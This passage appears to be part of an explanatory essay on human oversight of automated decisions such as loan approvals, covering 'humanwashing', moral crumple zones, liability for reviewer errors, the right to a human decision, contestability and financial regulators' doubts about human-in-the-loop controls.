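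A company can also benefit from merely advertising that a human is involved. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. They note that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim one. They would also drop the word "loop" for decisions such as loan approvals. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, but a loan decision doesn't return to where the information came from. However, companies could advertise "human oversight" just as easily. The paper's other suggestion, to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it, would be more useful.

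Rubber-stamping can also harm the person who does it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects a technical system by taking the blame for its failure. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. If only the operator is blamed, the organisation has less reason to fix the design.

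Chiodo and colleagues argue that arrangements that are easier to explain make responsibility harder to trace. They want the law to account for this trade-off and avoid "scapegoating" the human.

When the aim is to trace a mistake to an individual, there is a trade-off between making decisions easy to explain and making responsibility clear. But the law can hold a bank responsible for the combined work of its software and staff without determining which of them caused the error, much as it already holds employers responsible for mistakes their employees make at work. The bank could then choose the arrangement that is easier to explain, and applicants would still know whom to hold responsible.

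Suppose a bank allows 15 seconds per file, and a clerk confirms the system's refusal of an applicant based on someone else's debts. The bank could test whether the clerk had a real chance to notice the error by planting 100 files with similar errors in other clerks' ordinary workload. If they catch 90, the first clerk may have been careless. If they catch 10, almost anyone in that job would have missed the error, and the bank should be held responsible because it set the pace and chose the screen. The bank should be able to recover the cost from the system's supplier if the supplier concealed a fault.

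Employers keep the savings from automation and can insure against the cost of errors more easily than an applicant can. These are reasons to make them pay even for errors that nobody could have caught, though they may object. Employers should also have to prove that the reviewer had a real chance to catch the error, since they hold the records. The applicant needs the refusal reversed regardless of who is to blame.

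### A right to a human decision

Lawmakers can give people a right to have a human decide, instead of regulating how organisations arrange their decisions. According to a 2026 analysis, *The right to human decision*, the EU, the African Union, China, the United States and others have endorsed some version of this right. Together, they have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which courts usually can't enforce.

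The analysis distinguishes three forms of the right to a human decision. A person might be able to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opt out and have a human decide from the start, or insist that machines play no part in certain kinds of decision. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses it as an emerging human right, but acknowledges controversy over whether digital rights are becoming human rights at all.

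One argument for the right is that people, not machines, are responsible for automated decisions. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, gives this reason for including a "Right to a Human Determination" in its *Universal Guidelines for AI*. However, a bank's director can be responsible for a refusal without having seen the file, so this argument supports holding someone accountable more than it supports having a human decide each case.

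Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes cases that point in opposite directions. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found such pipes much less often.

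Huq tests four possible justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each person, and harm to others. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right. People may be less accurate than the machine, and their minds are also opaque. People also design and train the software, so Huq thinks the dispute is really about when a human takes part rather than whether one does.

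Huq would usually prefer an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A model is well calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% do default. Calibration alone would not be enough, because if 10% of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who should get a loan. Courts would also have to consider how well the model distinguishes between higher-risk and lower-risk applicants, and Huq wants the right to address privacy, discrimination and fair procedure as well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses Huq's proposal and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

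Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity, but wants more human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". For example, workers might help choose the software their employer uses, contest its decisions, and have representatives who monitor its overall effects.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink partly defends the human in the loop in a podcast episode described by Leiden University (2026). Fink accepts that people are not great at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but says they can provide the "ear" to which someone is entitled. Many of the experiments in which reviewers made predictions worse don't undermine this defence, because they did not measure whether anyone got a hearing. But the defence doesn't apply to a reviewer who never speaks to the person concerned.

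A right to appeal to a human is the easiest of the three forms to defend, because staff need to review only the decisions that someone disputes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for "a credible second look" by an impartial reviewer who can see the full record and works to a deadline. Colorado's new law shows how a legislature can weaken the right. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that people will be able to request human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could allow a company to refuse because review costs too much.

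*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that an explanation of the model is not enough for people to contest a decision, and that they should also be able to see the data used about them, add missing information and try a limited number of alternative inputs. They should also learn about "predictive multiplicity", where equally accurate models give different results for the same person. If six out of ten such models would have granted a loan, the applicant has a good argument that the refusal depended on the bank's arbitrary choice of model. Companies will object that testing inputs helps people game the system, which is presumably one reason to limit the number of attempts.

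The case for letting people opt out of automated decisions depends on who would do so. Suppose software gets 5% of loan decisions wrong and clerks get 10% wrong. If 500 typical applicants opt out, the errors among them double from 25 to 50. But applicants with unusual circumstances have the most reason to opt out. If the software is wrong about 20% of these applicants and clerks are wrong about only 8%, errors fall from 100 to 40 when 500 of them opt out. Applicants may know that their case is unusual when the model doesn't detect this. Some dishonest applicants would also opt out in the hope of persuading a clerk. A bank could also make decisions by clerks so slow that hardly anyone opted out.

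Excluding machines altogether is the most drastic form. It makes most sense when the decision expresses a judgement for which someone should have to take personal responsibility, such as whether to use lethal force or how much punishment an offender deserves, and less sense for tasks such as finding defective pipes. *The right to human decision* points out that exclusion is also difficult to define, because the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear and hybrid decisions will blur it further. For example, a judge might never see a risk score but read a report whose author relied on one. Texas's rule that insurers' software may not refuse care "wholly or partly" raises a similar difficulty.

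### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that a human in the loop is a good way to control AI. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). The board then asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, as Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reports.

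Scale is one reason to take these doubts seriously. If a bank's software made a million decisions a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the bank would need about 1,200 reviewers working seven-hour days. Trading software can also do a lot of damage before anyone reads the first alert. The Bank of England has been exploring ways to stop such systems as a whole, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A person with a kill switch is on the loop and must recognise quickly that something is wrong, but doesn't need to understand each trade.

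British banks already have to name senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This is a good remedy for the moral crumple zone, because a senior manager can hire more reviewers or withdraw a model, while a clerk can't. But it does little for someone refused a loan, since the manager won't review their application. *The Law of Stop* observes that a person contesting a loan wants the decision revisited rather than the model halted.

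Some in finance still support keeping a human in the loop. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reported in October that speakers at a Bloomberg event had stressed its importance, but asked how long that would last. Among legal scholars, Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, used hate speech moderation to argue that hybrid systems are the likely future of legal decision-making and offer some hope "if done well". Biber argues that meaningful human participation is necessary because automated decisions depend on people and organisations as well as software.

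The regulators and these defenders partly have different jobs in mind for the human. A clerk who approves a million results is a poor safeguard against a faulty model, but a clerk can still listen to an applicant and correct that person's file. A bank could stop having staff approve every routine decision and spend some of the time saved on hearing complaints more fully.
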